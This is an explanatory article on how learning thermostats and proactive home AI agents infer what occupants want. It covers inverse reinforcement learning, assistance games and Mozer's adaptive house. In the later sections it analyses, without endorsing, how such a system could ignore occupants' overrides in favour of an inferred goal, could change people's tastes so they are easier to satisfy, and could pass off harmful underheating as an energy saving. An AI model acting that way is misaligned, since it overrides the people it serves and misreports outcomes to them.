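# How ambient AI systems learn what occupants want without being told

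## Homes and offices that learn from what people do

Ambient AI systems control a building's heating, cooling, lighting or blinds by watching what its occupants do. An ordinary thermostat holds the temperature someone last chose or follows a timetable someone typed in. An ambient system builds its own timetable from when people turn the dial, switch on a lamp, walk past a sensor or leave the building, and revises it as it collects more data. The idea is older than today's products. In the 1990s, a house in Colorado learned from how its owner used the light switches. The familiar examples in 2026 are thermostats for homes and small businesses, and several companies are now adding AI agents meant to look after the rest of the household.

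The main difficulty, even in ordinary situations, is that a record of what people do may not show why they did it. For example, a learning thermostat might normally keep a living room at 21 °C until bedtime. One Tuesday evening in January, a guest finds the room stuffy, so the host turns the thermostat down to 18 °C at seven o'clock. The log records the day, the time and the temperature change, but not the guest's visit. It therefore doesn't show whether the host has begun to like cooler evenings, in which case the thermostat should aim for 18 °C next Tuesday as well, or was only being polite, in which case that setting will leave the household cold.

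According to *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*, Google's help page for older Nest learning thermostats, every adjustment goes into the schedule at first. After the initial learning period, an adjustment counts only if people make it on more than one day. Turning the heating down for a guest therefore matters a great deal in the first week of ownership and hardly at all a year later, unless the host does it again on another day. Treating repetition as a sign of habit is sensible, but the thermostat can mistake a three-night visit for a habit or miss a real change of taste that at first shows only once. Households with learning thermostats have described similar cases.

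### Terms

An *occupant* is anyone whose surroundings the system changes, so the host and the guest are both occupants. The host is probably also the *primary user*, the person who has the most control over the system because they installed it or hold its account. The guest, like a cleaner or a babysitter, is an *incidental user*, someone who is affected by the system but neither owns nor controls it.

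The 21 and the 18 are *setpoints*, target values that a controller tries to hold. The host made an *override* by turning the dial, manually replacing a setting the system chose. The software then forms an *inferred preference*, a conclusion about the temperature people want. If that conclusion is wrong, it is a *mistaken inference*. A thermostat can make one while working properly, for example by cooling the room every Tuesday because of a single visit, whereas a thermostat that reads 18 °C in a room at 21 °C has a faulty sensor. *Exception flagging* would let the host mark the change as one that the system should not learn from. For an unwanted temperature on the older Nests, Google instead suggests adjusting it until the thermostat learns the new value, or editing the schedule by hand.

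### Fixed, commanded and inferring systems

Much of what companies sell as smart home technology doesn't infer what anyone wants. Fixed automation follows a timer or a rule. For example, *Save more on your energy bill, automatically*, from the thermostat maker ecobee, describes a feature that pauses heating and cooling when a door or window stays open for more than five minutes. Commanded systems wait for a request by voice or app. Inferring systems draw conclusions from people's behaviour, then act on them or propose an action.

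The amount of AI in a product is a poor guide to whether it learns what occupants want. In its release notes for the Google Home app, Google (2026) describes automations that start when a camera recognises an event, such as a raccoon near the bins or a car door left open. Recognising the raccoon takes an advanced model, but the automation is still fixed because the user wrote the rule in plain words. The same notes include the voice command "Make the living room a little warmer". The software has to work out how much "a little" is, but the user has told it to make the room warmer and chosen when. The "suggested automations" in Android Authority's *Google Home throws smart home newbies a bone with 'suggested automations'* (2026) are prebuilt templates, not routines learned from the user's behaviour.

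"Learning" is also ambiguous, because many thermostats learn about the building rather than the people in it. Stacey on IoT, a smart-home news site, explains ecobee's Smart Recovery with the example of an old heating system that may need an hour to warm a house on a cold morning, while a more efficient one needs twenty minutes. The feature starts the equipment early so that the house reaches the next scheduled temperature on time. Honeywell Home's *What is Adaptive Recovery in my Lyric thermostat?* describes much the same function. In both, someone has already chosen the temperature and the hour, and the thermostat learns only how long the equipment takes. A thermometer can show when that estimate is wrong, but no instrument can show when a system has wrongly guessed what an occupant wanted.

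### The loop

An inferring system repeats a cycle of sensing, inferring, acting, observing the reaction and updating. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reviews 541 studies and compares smart heating to the sense-plan-act cycle. (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning.) It adds that residents bring things to the exchange that the machine lacks, including bodily sensation, memory, the social situation and worries about cost.

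Ambient AI systems start by sensing what occupants do, and each kind of signal records only a narrow part of it. The newest Nest Learning Thermostat, the fourth generation, uses temperature adjustments, the location of the user's phone and a motion sensor in the device, according to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*.

| Signal | What it directly records | What it leaves open |
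|---|---|---|
| Light switch or blind control | Someone operated it at a certain time | Who did so, and for whose sake |
| Setpoint change | The old target, the new target and the time | The reason, and how long it will hold |
| Motion sensor | Something moved within range | Whether a person is sitting still in the room |
| Door or window contact | The door or window opened or closed | Who came or went, if anyone |
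| Phone location | Where the phone is | Where people without a linked phone are |
| Silence (no override) | Nobody touched the control | Whether people were content, asleep, out or unaware |

The system then draws a conclusion about a person from these records. The entry from Tuesday evening fits at least four conclusions: the household wants 18 °C every evening, every weekday evening, every Tuesday evening, or only on that one night. Older Nests use pattern-matching to sort adjustments into daily, weekday and weekly habits, which requires more days of data. The system then changes a setpoint or asks permission to change it, and the occupant either overrides it or does not respond.

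The update can be as simple as a weighted correction:

new estimate = old estimate + *w* × (observed setting − old estimate)

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one observation moves the estimate. With *w* = 1, the host's change moves the estimate from 21 straight to 18. With *w* = 0.1, it moves the estimate to 20.7. A weight that starts high and falls over time would roughly match Google's description of a thermostat that learns quickly at first and adjusts less later. The formula is only an illustration. Older Nests differ from it because they use only temperatures that a person has set at least once, so they would never use 20.7 here, since nobody has set it.

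Once the system starts acting on what it has learned, its own actions affect the behaviour it records. Suppose the thermostat aims for 18 °C the following Tuesday, and the host puts on a jumper and leaves the dial alone. The log then shows an evening at 18 °C without an override, which looks like confirmation that the host wanted that temperature.

### What is on sale in late 2026

The fourth-generation Nest lets users choose whether it changes its schedule itself or asks first. In Automatic mode, the thermostat makes the change and then sends a notification. In Suggestions mode, it proposes each change, and the user accepts or rejects it. The third option is Off. Users can also erase the learned preferences, which Google recommends after a big change of routine, but they cannot undo it. According to Google's *An introduction to learning*, the older Nest Learning Thermostats and the Nest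 Thermostat E build a schedule after a few days of observation, while the cheaper Nest Thermostat does not learn preferences but does learn how long the home takes to reach a temperature.

A thermostat can keep inferring whether people are home after users turn off schedule learning. According to Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule*, the existing schedule stays in place, and the thermostat may still drop to an energy-saving temperature when its sensing indicates that everybody has left. Users have to disable that function separately.

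ecobee divides the work differently. Its Schedule Assistant compares the programmed schedule with the household's actual routine and recommends a new one, which the user can accept, change or save for later. A separate feature, Smart Home and Away, changes the temperature without asking when people leave and restores it when they return. Consumer Reports, which tests thermostats independently, found an ecobee model less proficient at learning a routine and adjusting by itself, and remarked that some users might prefer suggestions to changes made without them.

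Amazon's voice assistant Alexa has a feature called Hunches, which notices when a device is in an unusual state, such as a light left on at bedtime. Hunches is on by default, according to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*, but Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches* says the user must set up automatic actions before Alexa can act without a request. A thermostat that has learned its own schedule may then have two controllers. Amazon's *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (2020), a notice to device makers, addressed this by having Alexa and the device maker notify each other when the customer gives control to either one.

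It is hard to tell how much of Alexa's activity relies on inference. Amazon (2022) reported that Alexa started more than 30% of smart-home interactions without anyone speaking, but the figure includes Routines, which are often rules that users wrote. The current version, Alexa+, runs on large language models and is available to all customers in the United States and Canada. Amazon (2025) presents it mainly as an assistant that responds to requests, with occasional unprompted advice, such as leaving early when traffic is heavy. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes a larger role for learning. Its Omnisense platform combines signals from many sensors so that Alexa+ can learn the home's patterns and, for example, start a morning routine when it recognises a particular person.

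Newer products are advertised as *proactive agents*, AI systems that decide for themselves when to offer help or act. Domus Next (2026) announced one called SuperNori in July. It connects to household devices and calendars, learns a family's routines and follows a sequence of "notice → suggest → confirm → act"; the company says it is not designed to act unilaterally. According to TechPlugged's *Origen launches DOMIA, an LLM-powered smart home system*, DOMIA, from the Abu Dhabi company Origen, uses agents that learn daily habits, and it detects people with radar and laser ranging instead of cameras. UGREEN's HomeAgent, shown in Berlin in September, seems closer to a system that waits for commands, since people ask it to control devices, search camera footage or set up alerts, according to ChannelNews' *UGREEN Enters Smart Home Market With Local AI Ecosystem* (2026). A reporter at the launch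 called the hubs "expensive and unproven" in Cult of Mac's *The smart home gets smarter before Apple's big push begins* (2026).

In November, Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Samsung is testing agentic SmartThings features to run smarter automations*, found references in Samsung's smart-home app to an unreleased "Agentic Home" that would suggest automations and take actions on the user's behalf. Wilmot (2026), in *Apple's Adaptive Temperature feature is coming to Honeywell Home's smart thermostats*, reported in October that owners would not need a new device to get the feature.

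In these designs, companies are fairly willing to let a system act alone when it concludes that everyone is out or asleep, but are more inclined to have it ask before it rewrites a routine. A plausible reason for this rough pattern is that presence is a matter of fact, which sensors can at least partly determine, while a routine depends on what people want. The Nest's Automatic mode is the clearest exception.

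### What better prediction would leave unsettled

Mistaken inferences are the most obvious problem with such systems. People have to notice the error, work out that the system has learned something wrong, and find a way to correct it without teaching the system something else. Korus-Du and colleagues warn that automated control can produce results that are inappropriate or difficult to correct when inferred preferences do not match the household's situation. More data and better models should reduce these errors, but by how much is disputed.

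Better prediction does not resolve disagreements between occupants. Even if the thermostat had predicted perfectly that the host wanted 21 °C and the guest 18 °C, it would still have had one living room to heat, and the predictions would not determine whose wish should count for more. The motion sensor also registered the guest, who had not agreed to this and may not have known that the thermostat had a sensor. Greater accuracy does not solve this lack of consent and may make it worse, since a system that predicts people better usually has to record more about them.

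The evidence comes in several kinds, and none can replace the others. Company pages describe what a product is meant to do, but not how often it misjudges what people want. Theory can identify conclusions that no amount of behavioural data would support, but not how often this problem arises in real houses. A working prototype shows that a method can succeed in one building. Interviews can reveal why someone turned the dial, though they usually cover few households and rely on memory. Field trials measure what happens when a system takes over, but only among people who were willing to let it. Tests of AI agents put many systems through identical situations, which differ somewhat from daily life.

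Logs record exactly when people changed a setting and by how much, but not why. In January 2019, for example, a fire at a gas facility during extreme cold left Michigan short of heating fuel. At 10:30 one evening, the state sent a phone alert asking households to turn their thermostats down to 65 °F (about 18 °C) or lower. In *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?*, Brewer and Crozier (2025) compared Michigan with four neighbouring states, using five-minute readings from ecobee thermostats whose owners had donated their data. Michigan households lowered their settings by 1.1 °F on average. There was no meaningful compliance before the alert, and it began within five minutes afterwards.

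The researchers could explain the drop because they knew about the fire. From the thermostat readings alone, they would have seen only that many people suddenly chose cooler rooms. The emergency also lasted until midnight the next day, so a household that turned the heating down on both evenings made a similar change two days in a row. Under the rule for the older Nests, that is enough to count as a habit.

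## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about preferences

An observer with only the Michigan readings could have concluded that people had come to like cooler rooms, were worried about their bills, or were following an instruction. Computer scientists have studied the general problem of inferring goals from behaviour since the late 1990s, under the name *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction. It starts with a goal, written as a score for every action in every situation, and searches for the behaviour that scores highest overall.

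*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell that gave two reasons for inferring goals from behaviour: to model how people and animals learn, and to give a machine a goal to pursue. The second reason applies to thermostats. When a member of the household started working nights, a thermostat that only copied past settings would have none to copy for the new schedule. It could adjust if it had instead inferred that people want the living room warm whenever someone is sitting in it.

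### Why every goal fits the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how little behaviour establishes by itself. They describe a person using a policy, a reward function and a planner. The *policy*, π, lists what the person does in every situation. The *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The *planner*, p, turns wants into behaviour, and includes the person's habits, biases and mistakes as well as their reasoning. In symbols:

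p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any goal unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

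If someone turns the heating down from 21 °C to 19 °C every evening, the thermostat's log fits at least three explanations. The obvious one is that they want 19 °C and act sensibly. They might also not care about the temperature and turn the dial out of habit. Or they might want 21 °C and always choose the action that serves this wish worst. Nobody would take the last explanation seriously, but only because of what people already know about each other, not because of anything in the log.

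More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every turn of the dial. A thermostat could predict its household's behaviour perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal. The possible damage is also large, because whatever the machine does, its shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

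Opposite goals can lead to the same act even when people behave sensibly, as a poker example from the same paper shows. Alice holds a very strong hand, which Bob could beat only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is playing confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has that pair.

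When several theories fit the data, scientists usually follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this rule is not enough to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Running that planner on that reward function yields the policy, so the program cannot be much shorter than the shortest one for the policy alone. Some useless explanations come very close to this minimum because they need only the policy and a line or two of extra code. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows the policy. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, whatever it is.

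A realistic explanation needs a much longer program, because it has to specify how strong every bias is and when it operates. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for things, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. A preference for short programs would therefore favour the useless explanations. It would also fail to distinguish a goal from its opposite, because putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer.

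The claim about opposite goals is proved, assuming only a programming language that can express such operations briefly. The claim that realistic explanations must be long is a conjecture, although the arguments for it are good. Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inference is hopeless. People guess one another's wishes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The paper calls these "normative assumptions", and observation alone cannot supply them.

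Learning thermostats also rely on such assumptions, usually unstated. A thermostat that copies people's settings into its schedule treats whatever they do as what they want, which is one of the useless explanations above. This works well enough when people choose settings for their own comfort, but fails when a host turns the heating down for a guest.

### How much modest assumptions restore

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, accept that the impossibility result holds in general, but point out that a few assumptions make it possible to learn a person's preferences from behaviour. If a person is fully rational and the machine can set them a series of tasks, it can identify their reward function. Some weaker assumptions about rationality also suffice. Stating a preference can also be easier than demonstrating it. For example, saying that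 you would like coffee every morning at eight is less trouble than making it at eight for several days until a machine learns the pattern.

A thermostat can learn what its household prefers by trying different temperatures and recording which ones people change. This works only if people correct the temperatures they dislike. Asking them avoids that problem, but an answer is also behaviour, and the system has to assume that people know what they want and say so. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values. Still, it is much safer to assume that people usually mean what they say about room temperature than that they always do what they want.

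Many methods assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The value includes later consequences, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at high β they are almost always the best available. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that many reward functions still fit the same behaviour under this assumption. But if the assumption is true and the machine acts in the environment where it learned, all of them rank every possible policy in the same order, so the ambiguity does no harm.

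The assumption does not have to hold exactly. A method that relies on it still finds the best policy if people take every possible action at least occasionally and the best one most often. A thermostat could therefore still learn the right settings if someone knocked the dial now and then. It could not do so if the household meant to turn the heating down at bedtime but forgot on most nights, because the most common action would then be a mistake.

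The guarantee ends when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate prove that after even a tiny change in what actions lead to, reward functions that all fit the old behaviour can differ by the maximum on their measure of disagreement. Suppose that opening an old radiator valve leaves a bedroom comfortable on half of all nights and stuffy the other half. Someone who opens it anyway reveals how they value that mixture, but not how much they like the comfort or mind the stuffiness. If a new valve makes the room stuffy only one night in ten, the system needs those two separate values, which it never learned. The proof shows that such failures are possible, but not how often they would happen with a real thermostat.

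Other assumptions remove the ambiguity altogether but are implausible for heating. One, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits to van der Laan and colleagues (2026), is that the machine knows some way of behaving that brings the person zero reward on average in every situation. If that behaviour is leaving the dial alone, which seems the natural candidate, the assumption would be false in most homes, because doing nothing is worse in a freezing room than in a warm one. However, a thermostat can't easily avoid strong assumptions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that they are needed both when data is scarce and when situations are unfamiliar, and a household may touch its dial only a few times a week.

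### People who change their minds, and people who are still learning

Most methods also assume that people discount the future exponentially. A reward *t* steps away has the weight γ^t, so each further step of delay shrinks that weight by the same proportion. Experiments suggest that people are closer to hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. A hyperbolic discounter can make a plan and reverse it later without learning anything new.

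Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit afterwards is worth 30. With k = 1, the plan looks worthwhile in advance:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

Once the person has paid and reached the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. A "resolute" person sticks to the plan and exercises. A "naïve" one buys the membership and goes home. A "sophisticated" one foresees going home and never joins. All three have the same reward function and discounting, yet they behave differently.

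Some people's preferences change as a reward gets closer. A household might program cool evenings to save money, then turn the heating up when each evening comes. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment they consider, even unlimited observation of such people leaves their reward function too ambiguous to work out the best policy under a different way of discounting future rewards. A thermostat meant to serve the household's long-term interest would have to weigh comfort against cost without favouring immediate comfort, and the household's behaviour does not determine how to do that.

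New owners' behaviour can also mislead, because they may not yet know how to get what they want. Someone might set a thermostat to 25 °C because they think the room will warm up faster, not because they want it to reach 25 °C. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer watching a person who chooses badly at first and improves. It proves that the observer can recover the person's preferences in some versions of the problem and that no such guarantee is possible in others. With older Nest thermostats, owners' inexperience matters most in the first week, when the thermostat builds every adjustment into its schedule and owners have had the least practice.

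### One turn of the dial

A practical system can start with a short list of plausible explanations and give each a probability. Suppose someone turns the heating down to 19 °C one evening, and the thermostat considers just two. "Always wants 19 °C in the evening" has a starting probability of 0.2 and predicts a turn-down with probability 0.8. "One-off" has a starting probability of 0.8 and predicts a turn-down with probability 0.1. The numbers are invented. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the lasting preference:

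(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 0.67

A single adjustment has made the less likely explanation the more likely one. The result depends heavily on the prior. If it had been 0.05 instead of 0.2, the same adjustment would have raised the probability only to 0.30.

The next evening, the system sets 19 °C by itself and nobody objects. Assume that people who want 19 °C would certainly leave it alone. If the earlier change was a one-off, the setting is now wrong, and how much the silence means depends on how often people correct wrong settings. If they do so 80% of the time, silence has a probability of only 0.2 under the one-off explanation:

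0.67 / (0.67 + 0.33 × 0.2) = 0.91

If they correct wrong settings only 10% of the time, silence was likely either way, and the probability barely moves:

0.67 / (0.67 + 0.33 × 0.9) = 0.69

People may leave a wrong setting alone because they are asleep, have put on a jumper or do not know how to change it. A system that overestimates how often people correct wrong settings soon becomes far too confident that a setting is right. If it assumes a rate of 80% when the true rate is 10%, then after three evenings without a correction it puts the probability that the setting is right at 0.996 instead of 0.73. Even 0.73 is probably too high, because the calculation treats each evening as independent evidence, and someone who failed to notice the temperature on Wednesday may well fail to notice it on Thursday for the same reason.

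The result depends on which explanations are listed as much as on the numbers. A third explanation might be "would like 21 °C but is saving money", which also predicts a turn-down with probability 0.8 and no objection to 19 °C. Each evening then changes the probabilities of "wants 19 °C" and "is saving money" by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same however many evenings the thermostat observes. This is an example of the identification problem. The household's reaction to a fall in energy prices might distinguish the two explanations, and so might asking the occupants.

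### The meanings of an override

Several motives, including saving money, produce identical entries in a log. A review of 541 heating studies by Korus-Du and colleagues lists five things the same override can indicate. The examples and responses in this table are illustrations.

| Possible meaning | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The heating follows a work routine that has ended | Change the schedule |
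| A wish for control | An occupant dislikes unexplained automatic changes | Act less often and explain more, without revising the temperature |
| Household compromise | One person wants 19 °C, another 21 °C, and they settle on 20 °C | Keep the agreed setting without treating it as either person's preference |
| Care for someone vulnerable | A parent warms the room for a sick child | Keep the room warm until the child recovers |
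| Cost | A household turns the heating down because it cannot afford the schedule | Look for a cheaper way to keep the home warm enough |

The review found that research fields tend to interpret overrides differently. Control engineers may class an override as a prediction error, thermal-comfort researchers as a sign of discomfort, and energy-poverty researchers as an attempt to limit costs. Several of these interpretations can be true at once. According to Korus-Du and colleagues, a researcher trying to tell them apart would need to know not only what the log recorded but also the indoor conditions at the time, how the building responded, why the system chose its setting, what the household could afford and what the residents themselves said.

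Cost may be the most harmful motive to misread. A system that learns to heat to 16 °C from a household that cannot afford more will keep its members cold and report an energy saving. Korus-Du and colleagues warn that harmful underheating can pass for successful conservation. Correcting for energy prices would help, but low use can also come from efficient equipment or from heating only one room.

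The review gives evidence that all five motives occur, but it does not establish how common each one is. It covers only studies in English, 286 of them found through database searches and 255 by following citations, and sorts them by theme. A designer therefore could not use it to set starting probabilities for a thermostat.

### When to act, ask or do nothing

A system that is unsure what people want still has to decide how to act. In a 2026 lecture on proactive systems, Mutlu treats a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz as the foundation for this decision and quotes its central idea: "Ideal action under uncertainty hinges on a consideration of expected utility". This means the system should weigh the good and bad outcomes of each option by how likely they are. Horvitz tested the approach in LookOut, an email assistant that decided when to offer help with scheduling a meeting.

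For a home, let *p* be the probability that the occupant wants a change, *C* the cost of making an unwanted change, *M* the cost of failing to make a wanted one, and *k* the cost of interrupting someone with a question. If the answer is reliable and the system follows it, the expected costs are:

- act: (1 − p)C
- ask: k
- do nothing: pM

Acting is better than asking when (1 − p)C is less than k, which means that p must exceed 1 − k/C. If C = 10 and k = 1, this threshold is 0.9. Doing nothing is better than asking when p is below k/M, which is 0.25 if M = 4. With these values, the system should do nothing when p is below 0.25, ask when p is between 0.25 and 0.9, and act when p is above 0.9.

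The thermostat's confidence in the worked example was either 0.91 or 0.69, depending on how often people were assumed to correct wrong settings. At 0.91 it should change the heating, and at 0.69 it should ask. A wrong assumption about how attentive people are can therefore make it change the heating without a request when it should have asked.

The same rule gives very different results for a lamp and a door lock, again with invented costs:

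| Decision | C | M | k | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on a lamp | 2 | 1 | 1 | p below 0.67 | Never | p above 0.67 |
| Lower the heating | 10 | 4 | 1 | p below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.9 | p above 0.9 |
| Unlock the front door | 1,000 | 5 | 1 | p below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.999 | p above 0.999 |

Asking about the lamp is never worthwhile, because answering takes as much effort as reaching for the switch. Almost any real doubt about the lock justifies a question. A designer would also struggle to show that the system should act without asking, since checking that a probability of 0.999 is accurate takes thousands of recorded cases.

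The costs vary more than the table suggests. A fifth question in one day annoys people more than the first, and cooling a room by mistake is worse if a baby is sleeping in it. The rule also counts only one evening, so it undervalues asking when the answer would settle a routine. Suppose an unnoticed mistake would last for 30 evenings at a cost of 10 each. C is then 300, and the system should ask unless p exceeds 0.997. This supports the approach of several current products, which act without asking when a house seems empty but ask before they rewrite its schedule.

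### Machines that stay uncertain about the goal

In inverse reinforcement learning as first proposed, the machine watches a person who behaves as if nobody were learning from them. In an *assistance game*, the human and the machine act in the same problem and share one reward function, but only the human knows the part that describes the goal. The machine starts with probabilities over possible goals, revises them after each human action, and tries to maximise a reward it never observes directly. The idea goes back to Fern and colleagues, who called it a hidden-goal decision problem, and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

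A machine that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to ask questions and accept correction, because an override carries information about that goal. The human also has a reason to act differently. Leike and colleagues explain that both must trade off getting what the human wants now against communicating what that is. A host who knows that the thermostat is learning might open a window for a guest who finds the room stuffy and leave the dial alone, or turn the dial down further than necessary to make a preference clear.

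What an action reveals about a person's preferences depends on how that person acts in general. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the person's whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. A thermostat will infer too much from a casual adjustment if it is designed to assume its occupants are teaching it, and will miss a deliberate hint if it is designed to assume they are not. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods by which both sides can learn near-optimal behaviour over repeated encounters. But the human has to follow these methods too, which a family adjusting the heating is unlikely to do.

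The number of possible goals used to be a serious obstacle. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies mostly used about ten goals or fewer, in small grid worlds with tasks such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* works with about 10^400 possible goals. A weekly heating schedule with ten possible temperatures for each of its 168 hours has 10^168 versions, so the number of goals need no longer rule out this approach for a home.

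The harder requirement is a good set of starting probabilities. Leike and colleagues point out that an assistance game can perform only as well as its initial assumptions about what people might want. If those assumptions leave out the possibility that a household is saving money, the machine can become certain that the household likes 19 °C and have no reason to ask. The machine may also become too confident in its model of people's mistakes. If a thermostat infers that a household wants to save money and that its evening overrides are lapses of willpower, it could ignore the overrides to serve the inferred goal. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude more generally that if people are irrational, a machine that served their preferences as well as possible would not leave them in charge.

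### When the system changes what people want

All these methods are meant to find a preference that exists before the system acts, but living with the system may change it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of software that shows people manipulative advertisements, records their purchases and infers that they really like the products. A heating system could do something similar without anyone intending it. Suppose it lowers the evening temperature by a fraction of a degree each week to save energy. The household buys thicker jumpers and gets used to 18 °C, and the log then shows a long record of people content with 18 °C.

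There is historical evidence that heating can change tastes on a large scale. Korus-Du and colleagues describe how households once relied more on clothing, local heat and shared warm rooms, and how central heating later helped make steady, even warmth seem normal. They also report that repeated exposure to an environment shapes what people expect of it. Such changes are not necessarily bad, and someone who has come to enjoy a cooler bedroom may be glad of it. But a system judged by how well it satisfies preferences can improve its score by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

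Armstrong and Mindermann show why more careful reasoning does not automatically prevent this. Suppose that leaving a household alone is worth 8 by its present tastes. Getting it used to cooler rooms would be worth 7 by those same tastes, but 20 if the new taste counts as the household's own, since the system could satisfy that taste almost perfectly. Even if the system gives the second view a probability of only 0.1, the expected value of changing the household is:

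0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3

This is more than 8, so the system should go ahead, even though it assigns a 90% probability to the result being worse for the residents. The figures are invented, but the argument holds for any new taste that is easy enough to satisfy and involves little loss by the standards of the old one.

One precaution would be to judge the system by the temperatures people chose before it took over. But that baseline goes out of date as people age, have children or move house, and an earlier heating system had already influenced it. The system can also change more than people's temperature choices. Michael Mozer began adapting his schedule to the Colorado house that was learning from him.

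## A house trained by its owner's light switches

Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, lived in a converted 1905 schoolhouse outside Boulder. A renovation in 1992 added nearly five miles of cable for sensors. Mozer's *The Neural Network House* (1998) describes the system he and his students installed there, called ACHE ("adaptive control of home environments"). It was meant to run the lighting, heating, ventilation and hot water without anyone having to program it. Most technical demonstrations of adaptive homes gave little idea of what living in one was like, but Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, call this house a notable exception.

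The house had more than 75 sensors, which recorded the light, temperature, sound and movement in each room and whether each door and window was open. ACHE could switch the furnace, the water heater, two electric heaters and six ceiling fans. Lighting offered by far the most choices, with 22 banks of lights, each with 16 brightness levels. The main living space alone had seven banks, which allowed about 268 million combinations of brightness settings. To predict where people would go, the system divided the house into eight zones, most of them single rooms.

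### The case for ordinary controls

Mozer argued for such a house by pointing to the failure of programmable ones. Few people wanted to program a video recorder, he wrote, let alone a whole building, and a program needs rewriting whenever the household's routine changes. Mozer, Dodier and colleagues give examples in two sets of lecture slides. *The Adaptive House* quotes a newspaper story about a family who had no hot water for a bath if they forgot to select "home mode" when they came in from work. The later *Lessons From An Adaptive House* adds the case of a man in Idaho who kept pressing his "all off" button by mistake, so his installer changed it to require two presses.

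One lesson in the later slides is "Hide the interface". People in Mozer's house used light controls and thermostats much as they would in any other house. When they adjusted a light, they got the light they wanted and the system got a training signal. Occupants don't have to do anything extra, but they also can't flag exceptions, because a dimmer has no way to record that tonight is unusual.

In the same slides, Mozer also lists the value of giving occupants information for their decisions, such as what turning up the thermostat will cost. Yang and Newman similarly conclude from the project that an adaptive home has to "educate" its occupants about how it works, so that they can respond sensibly when part of it fails. This is hard to do with ordinary switches, because someone who finds the hall dark cannot tell from the switch whether a sensor has failed or the system has inferred that they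 prefer it dark.

### The price of an override

A system that simply copied people's settings would ignore the cost of energy. Mozer instead had ACHE minimise the average of two costs over time:

total cost = discomfort cost + energy cost

He measured both discomfort and energy use in money so that they could be added. For lighting, each device that someone adjusted by hand counted as 1 cent of discomfort, and electricity cost 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. One adjustment cost as much as 0.139 kWh, enough to run a 100-watt lamp for about 1.4 hours.

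At this exchange rate, avoiding an override matters much more than saving electricity on short visits. Running a 100-watt lamp for five minutes costs 0.06 cents, so one override counts as much as the electricity for about 17 such visits. Running the lamp at half power would save 0.03 cents a visit, which is worthwhile only if the occupant overrides it less than about once in 33 visits.

Nobody had measured the discomfort of an override, which was priced at 1 cent. Mozer explored two ways to set such prices. One estimates how much productive work people lose when the system doesn't meet their preferences. The other adjusts the price over several months according to what they are willing to pay for gas and electricity. This second method also infers preferences from behaviour, and has the usual problem that a household may accept discomfort because it is short of money.

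### How a room learns

A lighting controller has to respond within a fraction of a second. If it made a new decision about every 200 milliseconds, an occupant who walked in, put down a bag and reached for the dimmer 30 seconds later would be reacting to a decision made about 150 steps earlier. The controller would then have to identify which decision prompted the adjustment. Mozer and colleagues avoided this problem by making decisions only at noticeable events, such as someone entering a zone or a change in the daylight. Whatever happened before the next event counted towards that one decision.

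ACHE used *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate, *Q*, of the cost of each possible action in each situation. In general, that estimate includes later costs as well as immediate ones. A lighting decision has no lasting consequences, because the next decision can completely undo it, so ACHE gave the future no weight. The update then reduces to the same kind of weighted correction that a thermostat can apply to a setpoint:

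new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × c

Here *c* is the cost that followed the decision, and α is the learning rate, which was 0.3. At that rate, the last five times the controller tried a setting account for 83% of the weight in that setting's estimated cost.

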